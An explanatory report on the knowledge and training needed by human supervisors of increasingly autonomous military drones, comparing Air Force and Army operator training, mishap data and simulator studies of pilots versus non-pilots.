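# What the human supervisors of highly autonomous military aircraft need to know, and how their training changes with autonomy

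## What supervisors of autonomous aircraft do, and what they might need to know

Highly autonomous military aircraft are uncrewed and can taxi, take off, navigate and carry out parts of a combat mission without a person moving the controls. Each still has a human supervisor who gives it tasks, watches it, can intervene, and answers for what it does. With older uncrewed types, called remotely piloted aircraft, a person on the ground controls or directs the whole flight. Newer types, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), leave much more to software. The service plans a fleet of 1,000 of these semi-autonomous jets, which are meant to fight alongside crewed fighters, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

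Air forces have usually put rated pilots, who have completed military pilot training and hold the formal qualification, in charge of large uncrewed aircraft. Whether that still makes sense depends on which decisions are left to people, and this varies considerably between aircraft.

### One sortie at three levels of control

A crew on the ground can fly the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed propeller-driven drone, by hand with a stick, throttle and rudder pedals. The pilot of an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance jet, steers by selecting computer commands with a keyboard and mouse. The supervisor of a YFQ-44A, one of the first two CCA types, gives it a task, and software does the flying.

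People write different kinds of plans for the MQ-9, the Global Hawk and the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). When NASA used an MQ-9 to map wildfires, its team picked emergency landing sites within a 50-mile glide of the route and loaded a flight plan for the aircraft to follow if the radio link failed, as the research pilot Mark Pestana recounts in *Flying Unmanned Aircraft*. A Global Hawk's plan is closer to a full script, and the pilot sends commands to depart from it. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, said on a panel that planners need to supply requirements and constraints for a CCA (transcript in Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026).

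Launching a Reaper traditionally took a separate crew. Satellite signals arrive too late for comfortable hand flying near the ground, so a local crew took off and then handed the aircraft over to a crew in the United States. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* calls this remote split operations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, the training wing says the Reaper can now take off and land automatically but still needs a crew to ensure safety. A Global Hawk pilot starts the launch sequence from a shelter near the runway. For the YFQ-44A, the unit's operators uploaded the plan and started taxi and takeoff from a rugged laptop, according to The War Zone's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*.

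Reaper crews can fly the aircraft by hand, but for most of a long flight they don't, because the pilot typically uses an autopilot in transit. The Global Hawk's software does the steering, but its pilot can change height and speed along the planned track, override the heading, order a holding orbit, or send the aircraft to a chosen waypoint. Molinari warns in *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, a briefing on the aircraft, that the holding and waypoint commands do not guarantee that it will clear the terrain, so the pilot has to judge whether it will.

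The YFQ-44A carries two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy determines how to carry out a military task, which would otherwise depend on a pilot's tactical judgement. A flight in February 2026 showed the two layers working separately. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind mission software started a series of test tasks. Anduril, which builds the aircraft, then switched to its own mission software in mid-air and repeated the tasks, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026).

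Mission autonomy is an agent if it works out how to carry out a task instead of following a fixed script. The Mitchell Institute, an airpower research body, made the same distinction in a framework that Air & Space Forces Magazine published. In that framework, automation follows predetermined rules when a user commands it, while an autonomous system may choose the order of its tasks and how to do them, and may skip some. The autonomous system's behaviour is logical but not always predictable.

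Over the target area, a Reaper's pilot and sensor operator decide together where to look and whether to strike. On a Global Hawk, the sensor operator directs the sensors while the aircraft flies its pattern, and the pilot keeps track of what the aircraft cannot. *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (Cantwell, 2021) lists these things as borders, threats, fuel and failing systems. Cantwell, a brigadier general, flew the F-16 before the RQ-4D, a Global Hawk derivative that NATO operates.

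With a CCA, the orders become broader. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives, and the onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the tasks, so it is hard to judge how broad the directives were. More is public about a flight in February 2026, in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, another autonomous drone. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) lists orders to perform tactical manoeuvres, move waypoints, fly combat patrols and engage threats. Moving a waypoint is much like steering a Global Hawk, so one supervisor may shift between levels of control within a single flight. Under the Mitchell framework, a human flight lead would still have to consent to any use of weapons.

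If the data link fails, a Reaper flies to a preprogrammed area and waits there. People set this plan in advance, and it can become outdated. Cantwell describes an aircraft instructed to hold for three hours and then go home, but with fuel for only two. It will hold until the engine stops. Cantwell also describes pilots near a border deliberately shutting off the backup links, so that if the main link fails, the aircraft turns away immediately instead of searching several seconds for another connection. Designers want future aircraft to keep working without a long-range link. A supervisor could then know the aircraft's task and limits, but not exactly what it would do while out of contact.

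A squadron commander named Mathewson told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that manually landing a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, was "more challenging than landing an F-15". Pilots could not hear the engine or feel the aircraft move, and they had little peripheral vision. The Global Hawk lands itself and breaks off the approach if it detects a problem with its navigation, approach angle or fuel balance, though the pilot can also order it to break off or prevent it from doing so. Anduril stated in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype* that the YFQ-44A returns at the push of a button.

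A CCA differs most from a human wingman in the debrief. Crews normally ask a wingman why he or she did something, and keep asking until they find the mistake in perception, decision or execution. After early mission autonomy flights, software engineers had to search through code for the answer, which Jensen judged unworkable in a pilots' debrief. Jensen would like a language model to explain what the software did and why. In the longer term, the unit hopes to send a complaint to the vendor after landing and fly corrected software the next morning. The supervisor would then have to relearn some of the aircraft's behavior just as quickly.

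### Four kinds of knowledge

*Flying skill* is the ability to control an aircraft by hand. A Reaper pilot landing manually needs it to decide how far to correct in the last seconds before touchdown, using one camera with a 30-degree view. NASA's pilots practised this in a simulator that reproduced the satellite delay. A Global Hawk pilot has almost no chance to use this skill. Molinari explains that if the aircraft enters an abnormal attitude, the pilot can only terminate the flight or wait to see whether the aircraft recovers.

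*Aeronautical knowledge* covers airspace, weather, fuel, aircraft performance, traffic separation and emergencies. Pestana calls much of this "airmanship" and insists that flying is far more than moving a stick and throttle. In an example from Cantwell, an RQ-4D that breaks off its landing will climb and perhaps hold, which is normally safe. But if the aircraft has descended through icing, the climb would take it back into the ice, so the pilot blocks the automatic go-around. Blocking it takes only a mouse click, but the pilot has to understand icing and know what the software will do next.

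*Tactical knowledge* means understanding threats, weapons, formations, timing and the commander's intent. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025) describes an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that finds a target and alerts a fighter pilot. The pilot must then decide whether to send a nearby collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) to attack it or to suppress the enemy's air defences.

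*Agent knowledge* is an understanding of what the autonomy's makers trained or programmed it to do, where it fails, and how to tell. Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, needed it during a simple test. The agent had to hold an altitude and speed and choose which way to turn to stay inside a mapped area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. An unexpected turn by an autopilot means a fault, but Search (2026) argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that an agent's unexpected turn may be a sound solution that nobody thought of. The supervisor has to decide which it is before stepping in. Search had an expert on call that day. He could also draw on his aeronautical knowledge, which was relevant because an odd turn matters most when other aircraft are near.

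### Four answers

Those who want the supervisor to be a pilot tend to start from how fighters already work. The Mitchell framework treats autonomous aircraft as wingmen to a human flight lead and bases its categories on the mental tasks of combat pilots. In the U.S. Air Force's *Untethered MQ-9 from Creech lands at Holloman*, a speaker at the Reaper training base in New Mexico, identified only as Dustin, expected landings to require only a command from the pilot, but said there would always be a need for a pilot.

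A second camp wants the supervisor to be a tactician, who may never have flown. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, comes close to this view. It foresees airmen on the ground and in the air directing networks of uncrewed aircraft, responding to changes in the threat and redirecting aircraft. This work resembles that of an air battle manager, an officer who directs other aircraft from a radar aircraft or ground station and is usually not a pilot. However, the paper does not say that airmen on the ground need no flying background.

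Asked whether crews needed a guidebook and training syllabus for the control tablet, Jensen replied that nobody has a manual for a smartphone and that the tablet should be as easy to use. According to Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the acquisition programme, pilots at first wanted every piece of information and control over every detail. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it instructions more like plays in a team sport. These were pilots, however, so their growing ease with the tablet does not show that other people would manage as well. Jensen also conceded that managing the extra aircraft currently imposes a high mental burden.

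Search puts knowledge of the agent first. He wants a manual for commanding agents on any airframe. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software and have operators compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training. He would teach this to combat operators generally. In February 2026, Jensen's unit was still working out whether existing specialties would be enough for this work or the Air Force would have to create a new one.

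The people who handle the aircraft need not all know the same things. Jensen expects potentially dozens of people to handle a CCA in a day. Using a laptop to start the aircraft taxiing and choosing a target from a fighter cockpit call for different people, or at least different training.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

The case for training supervisors heavily, even when they seldom have to act, goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. People then have to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

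Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while one who has only been watching may overshoot in both directions and cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so taking over requires more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant before taking control, but someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time.

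Monitoring is harder than it looks. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster than they do and uses more data. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear what that judgement is worth if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

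Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies more than set responses.

This is an argument with supporting observations, and research on missile crews and airline pilots has since tested parts of it. The point about manual skill applies to a Reaper, which a crew may have to land by hand, but much less to a YFQ-44A, which has no stick for anyone to take over. The points about knowledge and monitoring apply to both.

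Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, which their successors would not have. Cantwell had flown F-16s, and Search had flown Reapers and graduated from test pilot school. If the concern is right, their performance is a poor guide to how someone who has only ever supervised would do. Bainbridge had doubts about very good displays too, because an operator who takes in information without having to think about it may learn little about the process behind it, and may not understand that process well enough when conditions become abnormal. A tablet as easy to use as a smartphone could therefore shorten the lessons on which button to press without reducing the need for other training.

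## Predator and Gray Eagle: Air Force pilots and Army soldiers flying similar drones

The US Air Force and the US Army have flown similar drones with operators from very different backgrounds. The Army's drone, first called the Sky Warrior and later the Gray Eagle, is a variant of the Air Force's Predator from the same manufacturer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2009 that the two had similar capabilities. For years the Air Force accepted only officers who had already qualified on crewed aircraft, while the Army used enlisted soldiers and never taught them to fly one. Bainbridge suspected that early automation relied on the skills its first operators had learned before it was introduced, and the Army had no such first generation. If the person in charge of such a drone needs a pilot's background, the Army's record should be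 worse.

### Why the Air Force wanted pilots

In the late 1990s the Air Force let only officers who were fixed-wing pilots, or navigators with a civilian commercial pilot's licence and an instrument rating (the qualification for flying on instruments alone), control a Predator. Pilot school took about 52 weeks. Graduates then had to qualify on a crewed aircraft, such as the F-15 fighter or the C-130 transport, before starting the nine-week Predator course. The Army trained soldiers with no flying experience to operate the Hunter, a reconnaissance drone with a shorter range, in a 23-week course.

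Weeks (2000), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications*, examined why the Air Force assigned pilots to a job that other services gave to enlisted people, even though it was 855 pilots short and expected to be 2,000 short by 2002. Weeks, a scientist at the Air Force's research laboratory, read the regulations and interviewed operators, engineers and officials. The main reason was the airspace the aircraft used. In March 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator, had declared that remotely operated aircraft were aircraft, so whoever controlled one needed the right rating for its airspace. The Hunter stayed below 15,000 feet and within about 145 nautical miles of its operator, and could fly in restricted airspace, where no instrument rating was necessary. The Predator could reach 25,000 feet and operate 400 nautical miles away, which took it into airspace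 where its pilot needed an instrument rating.

Nobody had established which skills the job required, and Weeks called for research to find out. The closest evidence was a 1998 survey in which Predator operators called experience flying crewed aircraft essential. But the Air Force required its operators to have that experience, so they had no colleagues without it to compare themselves with.

The airspace explanation is also incomplete. The Predator syllabus that Weeks cites for the pilot requirement dates from February 1998, thirteen months before the FAA's notice, so the notice could justify the requirement but could hardly have caused it. Civilians can also earn an instrument rating without military wings or an officer's commission. Weeks argued separately for putting officers in command of drone missions, drawing on the military scholar Stephen Rosen's claim that armed forces adopt new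 technology successfully when respected officers build careers around it. That may be good advice for an institution, but it does not address what an operator needs to know.

The training given or recommended for two aircraft in the study differed widely, although their controls were similar. The British Army's Phoenix flew itself between waypoints, and its controller intervened by picking an altitude, a heading or a holding pattern from a menu. Artillery soldiers learned to do this in three weeks. The Global Hawk's test controllers also intervened by choosing from a list of commands, but they recommended using pilots with an instrument rating and more than 500 flying hours, who would then train for 200 to 250 hours in a simulator. The Phoenix flew up to about 38 nautical miles away and about 8,000 feet high, while the Global Hawk was meant to cross continents above 50,000 feet. The distance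 flown and the other air traffic along the way seem to have influenced training more than the method of control did.

A 1999 briefing on the Army's own crews reported no evidence that operators needed to be rated pilots, whether they sat in the control station or stood beside the runway to fly take-offs and landings by hand. The Army did want rated aviators' skills for managing the mission, which covered airspace, safety, common standards and maintenance. Marine aviation officers who commanded missions with the Pioneer, another short-range drone, similarly told Weeks that the mission commander had to understand air operations and the danger of flying near crewed aircraft.

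The Army thought that a drone crew needed aeronautical knowledge, but that the person at the controls did not have to be the one who had it. As software takes over the controls in later aircraft, the work left to people looks more like the mission manager's job, for which even the Army wanted aviators.

The Army also valued an unusual kind of flying skill, the ability to fly a radio-controlled model aeroplane. It tested this skill when choosing Hunter soldiers for the job beside the runway, which the briefing called the critical position for safety. The Army interviewed candidates and watched them fly a model, and those who passed took a further 16-week course.

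### The Air Force teaches officers who had never flown

The Air Force changed its rule because it did not have enough pilots. It needed about 400 drone pilots in 2008 and close to 1,650 by 2016, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017). In September 2008 Gen. Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff, announced that 100 new pilot-school graduates would go straight to drones each year, and that the Air Force would run test classes to find out whether officers with no pilot training could learn the job.

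Three of the pilot-school graduates, who had already had at least a year of flying lessons, finished the Predator course in April 2009. The course consisted of 84 hours in the classroom, 16 in a simulator and eight in flight, according to Shephard Media's *First group of UPT pilots graduate from Predator training*. The test classes drew on communications officers, security officers, medical staff and a few navigators.

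According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (2010), these students began with six weeks in Pueblo, Colorado, flying light aircraft for a little over 18 hours. They then spent ten weeks on instrument flying at Randolph Air Force Base in Texas, with 36 missions in a simulator of the T-6 training aircraft but none in the aircraft itself. They shared a flight room with ordinary student pilots, took the same daily quizzes on emergencies, and received weather briefings. A final month covered sensors, weapons, air defences and talking to troops on the ground, and ended with an exercise in which pilots and sensor operators planned an attack together. The programme took about five months, roughly half the length of pilot school. Students then trained for several months on the Predator or Reaper.

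After two classes, the Air Force raised students' flying time from 18 hours to 37 so that they would get used to operating in three dimensions and learn more flight discipline. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Ramp Up* (2011) puts the original figure at 13 to 14 hours but also reports that it was too low. Maj. Gen. James Whitmore of the training command said that the first students lacked the airborne experience to convert to real drones, and that the combat command which received them had asked for better airmanship. Many students in the later classes compared well with retrained pilots, though results varied widely.

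This is some of the better evidence that a modest amount of real flying helps, because the flying hours roughly doubled while the aircraft and the type of student stayed much the same. The evidence is still limited, because the Air Force expanded other coursework at the same time and there were only five classes of about ten people. An Air Staff official warned then that the sample was too small for the early findings to mean much.

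The Air Force made the new job a permanent career field, with the specialty code 18X, and the first regular class started in January 2011. By 2015, students in the field spent five months flying a small aircraft for 39 hours, learning instrument flying in a simulator and studying drone operations in a classroom. They then took a four-month course on a particular drone, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). Full pilot training involved about 200 flying hours, about five times as many.

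Instructors at Randolph later added chat windows and moving maps to the T-6 simulators, because drone pilots have to absorb far more data than students in a crewed trainer. One instructor told Air Force Reserve Command that a large part of drone training is "cross-check and task management". The simulators still imitated a crewed aircraft, but the instructors were using them to teach students to divide their attention.

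Experienced instructors were still unsure whether 18X students had flown enough. In 2014 the 11th Reconnaissance Squadron compared them with graduates of ordinary pilot school. Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014) reports that the 18X group needed more check rides, the flights on which an examiner tests a student, and that Maj. Jack Antedomenico concluded that a private pilot's licence was "a necessary foundation".

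Check rides measure progress through a course, which may not predict how someone performs on operations a year later. Antedomenico also worked at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews learned launch and recovery, the part of the job that depended most on hand flying. A private licence is also a small requirement, only slightly more than the light-aircraft phase of the 18X course as Whitmore had described it. The squadron's finding therefore supports some experience in a real cockpit much more than it supports the old requirement for a full military pilot.

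The new career field was slow to replace pilots borrowed from crewed aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The RPA Fix* reported that in July 2015 the Air Force was again diverting new pilot-school graduates to drones, 80 of them over a year, because its drone school was producing little more than half the pilots it needed. In March 2016 pilots on loan from crewed aircraft still filled 37 per cent of the drone posts, and they took their experience with them when they went back.

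Two later changes bear on whether the 18X course was enough. The Reaper's automatic take-off and landing removes much of the hand flying that the 2014 students had to learn. And in 2025, 18X officers first became eligible for command pilot, the highest pilot rating, on drone flying alone. The rating requires 15 years as a rated pilot and 3,000 flying hours, according to Nuzzi's *18X hits major milestone*. Drone pilots averaged about 900 hours a year in 2015, by an Air Force estimate, and at that pace would pass 3,000 in under four years. The first 18X officers had to wait for the 15 years because their career field was new. The rating recognises long service and doesn't measure how they compare with pilots who came from crewed aircraft. But officers who trained on drones from the start are now senior enough to run squadrons, and one of them, Lt. Col. Ahmed Nelson, commands the 17th Attack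 Squadron.

### Soldiers and automatic landing

In 2015, before the Army created its newer drone specialties, its operators took an eight-week common course in aerodynamics, flight safety and navigation, then spent 12 to 25 weeks on one type of drone. They learned to launch and recover it, carry out reconnaissance, and operate both the sensors and the flight controls. The training took between five and eight months in total, compared with nine for an 18X officer. The clearest difference was that 18X officers spent 39 hours flying a light aircraft, while soldiers spent none.

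Soldiers could manage without those hours partly because they did not have to land the aircraft by hand. Both the Sky Warrior and the Shadow, a much smaller Army drone, used a radar beside the runway to track a transponder on the aircraft. Software compared the aircraft's position with the correct glide path and sent it commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the aircraft too far off the path, the software broke off the approach and brought the aircraft round to try again. A vice-president at AAI, which makes the Shadow, told GCN in October 2009 that the system had handled more than 100,000 missions and had caused very few landing incidents.

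The Predator had nothing like this. Brig. Gen. Guy Walsh, whose wing launched and recovered Predators at Kandahar in Afghanistan, said pilots worked through a keyboard and saw the world as if through a drinking straw. At the end of a mission, with most of its fuel gone, the aircraft was light and hard to control in a crosswind, and there was often no better-aligned runway nearby. Walsh thought a stick and rudder made the job much easier.

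In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing chief weapons buyer, said publicly that the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it had ever bought, and that the control station or the pilot was to blame for a significant fraction of the losses. The Army's drones landed themselves, and the Army had lost "an insignificant fraction" of them. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* presented this as a contest that cheaply trained sergeants with autopilots had won against commissioned pilots. An Army sergeant qualified on both the Shadow and the Sky Warrior told The Register that training in crewed aircraft was irrelevant to drones.

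Young's figures support a narrower claim, that automatic landing could have prevented some Predator losses but not most. By March 2009 the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in accidents. In Stars and Stripes' *Official*, a defence official blamed human error for 36 per cent of the mishaps and said that roughly half of those happened during landing, or about 12 aircraft. GCN reported that 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing, or about ten. Young told Defense Daily that automatic landing could probably have prevented a sixth of the losses, or about 11. The three figures are close, and by any of them more than 50 Predators crashed for reasons that automatic landing would not have fixed. Young expected losses to fall by only a quarter even if control stations were improved as well.

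There was less evidence for the comparison with the Army. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Pentagon spokesman later said control station problems lay behind many of the human errors, and that the department had no Army data to compare with the Predator's. The magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, also gave the service's defense. Nobody had an automatic landing system ready for the Predator, and the Global Hawk's was too heavy. The Air Force had already reduced landing accidents by moving launch crews to the war zone, where the signal delay was shorter. The Pentagon had told the service to put as many drones as possible over Iraq and Afghanistan, and it was keeping 35 patrols in the air at once. The Army's Sky Warrior was still years from being ready for combat. Much of the Army's good record must therefore have come from smaller aircraft on shorter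 flights.

### Army units that hardly flew

The Army soon had its own problem, which had more to do with practice than with selection. Early in 2015 its chief of staff ordered a review of whether poor training was causing drone mishaps in combat. Reviewers graded each Shadow unit by the hours it had flown in the 2014 fiscal year (October 2013 to September 2014). Units with more than 440 hours earned the top grade, while those with fewer than 340 fell into the bottom two grades, meaning they were untrained in at least one of their essential tasks.

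Of the 65 Shadow units at their home bases, 61 had the bottom grades. Those 61 had flown an average of 150 hours. Of the 13 deployed units, 11 had the top grade and the other two had the second-highest.

Soldiers in all eight of GAO's Army discussion groups said they could not complete their training in their units and spent much of their time mowing lawns, cleaning buildings and standing guard. One had flown 36 training hours in three years, when the requirement was 24 a year. Most Shadow units belonged to larger ground formations, and soldiers in seven of the eight groups said the leaders above them did not understand what drone operators needed. The Army's readiness reports left out operators' training levels. Officials had marked units as available to deploy and later discovered that a significant portion of their operators had not finished training.

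Teaching also suffered. To staff a growing number of units, the Army waived some entry requirements for its instructor course, such as minimum flight hours, for about 40 per cent of the operators who attended between late 2012 and February 2015. It stopped waiving the proficiency requirements in fiscal 2015 but could still waive those for experience.

Little had improved by the time of GAO's next review. In fiscal 2015, 61 of 73 home-based Shadow units averaged 129 hours against a goal of 340. In the first nine months of fiscal 2016, 68 of 78 units averaged 79 hours. Army officials blamed poor facilities, too little airspace and being unable to fly more than one aircraft at a time. The Army also could not show that its selection test predicted who would succeed in training or on the job, whereas Air Force researchers had evidence that their service's test predicted who would complete the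 course.

The Air Force also had a training gap, for nearly the opposite reason. In seven squadrons at Creech, on average only 35 per cent of pilots completed the training for all their required missions in fiscal 2014. They flew constantly, but almost entirely on real operations, which left little time to practise anything those operations did not call for. So a Reaper pilot could have thousands of flying hours and still be out of practice at a particular task, and the total hours would not reveal it.

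### What the mishap figures can bear

The services classify mishaps by severity. Class A, the most severe, covers any mishap that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs more than a set threshold. That threshold was $1 million until about 2010, then $2 million, and $2.5 million by 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025).

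The U.S. Air Force's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* gives the clearest published rate for the Air Force, covering fiscal 2011. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) gives yearly totals for later years. For the Army, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (2021), by Koch, a warrant officer at the Army's safety centre, gives the share of mishaps caused by human error.

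| Fleet | Period | Mishaps | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Predator | 1994 to March 2009 | 65 aircraft lost; human error in 36% | Out of 195 bought (GCN) |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2011 | 13 Class A | 3.83 per 100,000 flight hours (U.S. Air Force) |
| All Air Force drones | 2018 to 2022 | 3, 6, 6, 6 and 4 Class A | Yearly counts without flight hours (*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea*) |
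| All Air Force drones | 2023 to early August 2025 | 9, 7 and 3 Class A | As above |
| Army Shadow | Fiscal 2016 to 2018 | Human error in 17% | Share of all Shadow mishaps (Koch) |
| Army Shadow | Fiscal 2019 to 2021 | Human error in 40% | Share of all Shadow mishaps (Koch) |
| Army Gray Eagle | Five years to fiscal 2021 | Human error in 41% | Share of Class A to C mishaps (Koch) |

The Air Force's rate had already improved greatly by 2011. An Air Force analyst said that the Predator's rate was approaching the F-16's, and that the Reaper and Global Hawk had lower cumulative rates than the F-16. The analyst credited both design changes and better pilot training, but did not say how much each had contributed.

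The Air Force has had fewer Class A drone mishaps a year since 2018 than in the few years before, although the yearly counts since 2018 seem to show a rise. It had 87 in the decade to August 2025, and only 44 of them happened in 2018 or later. The other 43 must have happened in the two or three years before that, at 14 or more a year, compared with nine in 2023. A rise since 2018 would not point to drone crews in particular, since the rate of severe accidents across all US military aviation was 55 per cent higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025).

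Pilots do not cause all of the crashes. Task & Purpose reported that accidents had destroyed 12 Reapers since 2021, and that investigators traced some of the losses to pilots' mistakes and others to mechanical failures. One aircraft lost its propeller over the Mediterranean in 2024, a failure that would have happened whether a pilot or a soldier was flying it.

The Army's figures are more worrying. The Shadow fleet flew 77,286 hours in fiscal 2017 and only about 30,700 in fiscal 2021, while its rate of Class B and C mishaps, the less costly kinds, nearly doubled. Human error's share of mishaps rose from 17 to 40 per cent, and because the overall rate was also climbing, a drop in equipment failures alone cannot explain that rise. The pattern fits skill fade, and Army officials had already told GAO that training shortfalls contributed to mishaps. Koch puts more weight on supervisors who did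 not enforce checklists. Both explanations may be true, since people who rarely fly also have fewer chances to be corrected.

Automatic landing would not have prevented any of the accidents Koch describes. One crew did not load the terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another ignored an ice warning and did not de-ice the aircraft, which then could not generate enough lift on take-off. A third did not correctly upload the instructions for a lost radio link and left an antenna pointing the wrong way, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and ditched. A fourth launched in the wrong flight mode, with the controls set so that the aircraft pitched down at once.

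Crews were now making their errors during preparation instead of landing. Hand-flying skill would have helped them little. It might have helped a good deal to read the checklist, and to know what ice does to a wing or what the aircraft will do with bad instructions once the link drops.

The Predator's 36 per cent and the Gray Eagle's 41 per cent cannot show whether pilots and soldiers err about equally often. Each is a share of all mishaps, so it rises when engines become more reliable, even if people make no more mistakes. The Predator figure covers aircraft destroyed up to 2009, while the Gray Eagle figure includes much less costly accidents from a decade later. Investigators also have to decide what counts as human error. *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (Manning, Rash and colleagues, 2004) found individual unsafe acts in about 61 per cent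 of 18 Army accidents that involved human error, but it described its sorting as somewhat subjective and some of the accident reports as incomplete. At that time the Army recorded drone crashes as ground accidents.

Besides differences in record-keeping, the fleets differed in ways that make their mishap rates hard to compare. A Shadow weighed about 330 pounds, took off from a launcher and stayed within radio range of soldiers in the same theatre. A Predator cost $3 million to $4 million, and a crew in Nevada controlled it for most of its flight. The Gray Eagle is a fairer comparison with the Predator, but it arrived later and had automatic landing built in. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) points out that a fleet's cumulative mishap rate generally falls as it gathers flying hours, so a young fleet will tend to look worse than an old one regardless of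 who flies it. The backgrounds of Air Force drone pilots also changed, from veterans of fighters and transports in 2005 to a mixture of borrowed pilots, new graduates and 18X officers ten years later.

Comparisons within one service hold more of these factors constant. When the Air Force gave its test students twice as many hours in light aircraft, their results seem to have improved. Shadow units had the same recruits and aircraft on deployment as at home but flew far more, and all 13 deployed units earned one of the top two grades, compared with four of the 65 at home. Human error accounted for a larger share of Shadow mishaps in the years when the fleet flew less. These comparisons suggest that regular practice matters whatever an operator's background, and that a few dozen hours in a real aircraft may be worthwhile. They do not show whether a pilot would supervise a self-landing drone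 better than an equally well-practised soldier, which would require testing both on the same task at the same controls.

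## Experiments that compared pilots with people who had never flown

Since at least 2002, researchers have had people with different amounts of flying experience fly the same simulated drone. This avoids the main weakness of the mishap figures, which come from different aircraft doing different work. Most of the experiments were small, though, and they measured different abilities. Pilots were better at some tasks, such as holding a course, but no better at others, such as spotting traffic.

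### Landing and steering

In a study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Schreiber and colleagues (2002) examined how earlier flying experience affects people learning to operate the Predator. Aviation Today (2005) reports that 150 to 200 flying hours were enough for most pilots to learn the stick-and-rudder skills for basic Predator manoeuvres and landings. Pilots with more experience did not do significantly better on the simulated tasks, and they might have to unlearn some habits, such as relying on their sense of balance and peripheral vision.

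Full military pilot training provides about 200 flying hours, so by this measure the extra fighter or transport experience that the Air Force once required added little to a Predator pilot's skill at flying by hand. The 39 hours that 18X officers flew in 2015 are well short of 150 but could still be enough, because the finding doesn't establish the minimum experience needed.

Gamers may pick up the same skill without flying. McKinley and colleagues (2011) compared ten experienced pilots, ten experienced video game players and a control group of ten. According to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of research on drone pilots' skills, the pilots were no better than the gamers at landing a simulated drone. The gamers beat both other groups in a war game that required quick responses to several incoming threats. The researchers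 concluded that gaming helped most with motor control and coordination.

An earlier Air Force thesis, *The Effects of Commercial Video Game Playing* (Triplett, 2008), suggests why pilots had no advantage. Triplett interviewed nine people, including pilots of crewed aircraft, Predator pilots and gamers, and identified several skills that fighter pilots do not use with a drone, such as feeling a change in the aircraft's performance or using peripheral vision to judge a landing. Gamers had never relied on those cues. The evidence is limited because the sample was small and people in interviews can report only the skills they believe they use.

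Pilots had a clear advantage over people who had never flown when they steered by computer command. Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, tested 16 pilots and 16 non-pilots at an FAA laboratory in Oklahoma City. The pilots had between 73 and 3,000 flying hours, with a median of 265. Each simulated flight covered a 60-mile route and took about 40 minutes. Half of each group set the heading and altitude by clicking buttons with a mouse, while the other half watched software follow the route. Williams calls the first mode manual, but nobody used a stick, and the work resembled steering a Global Hawk.

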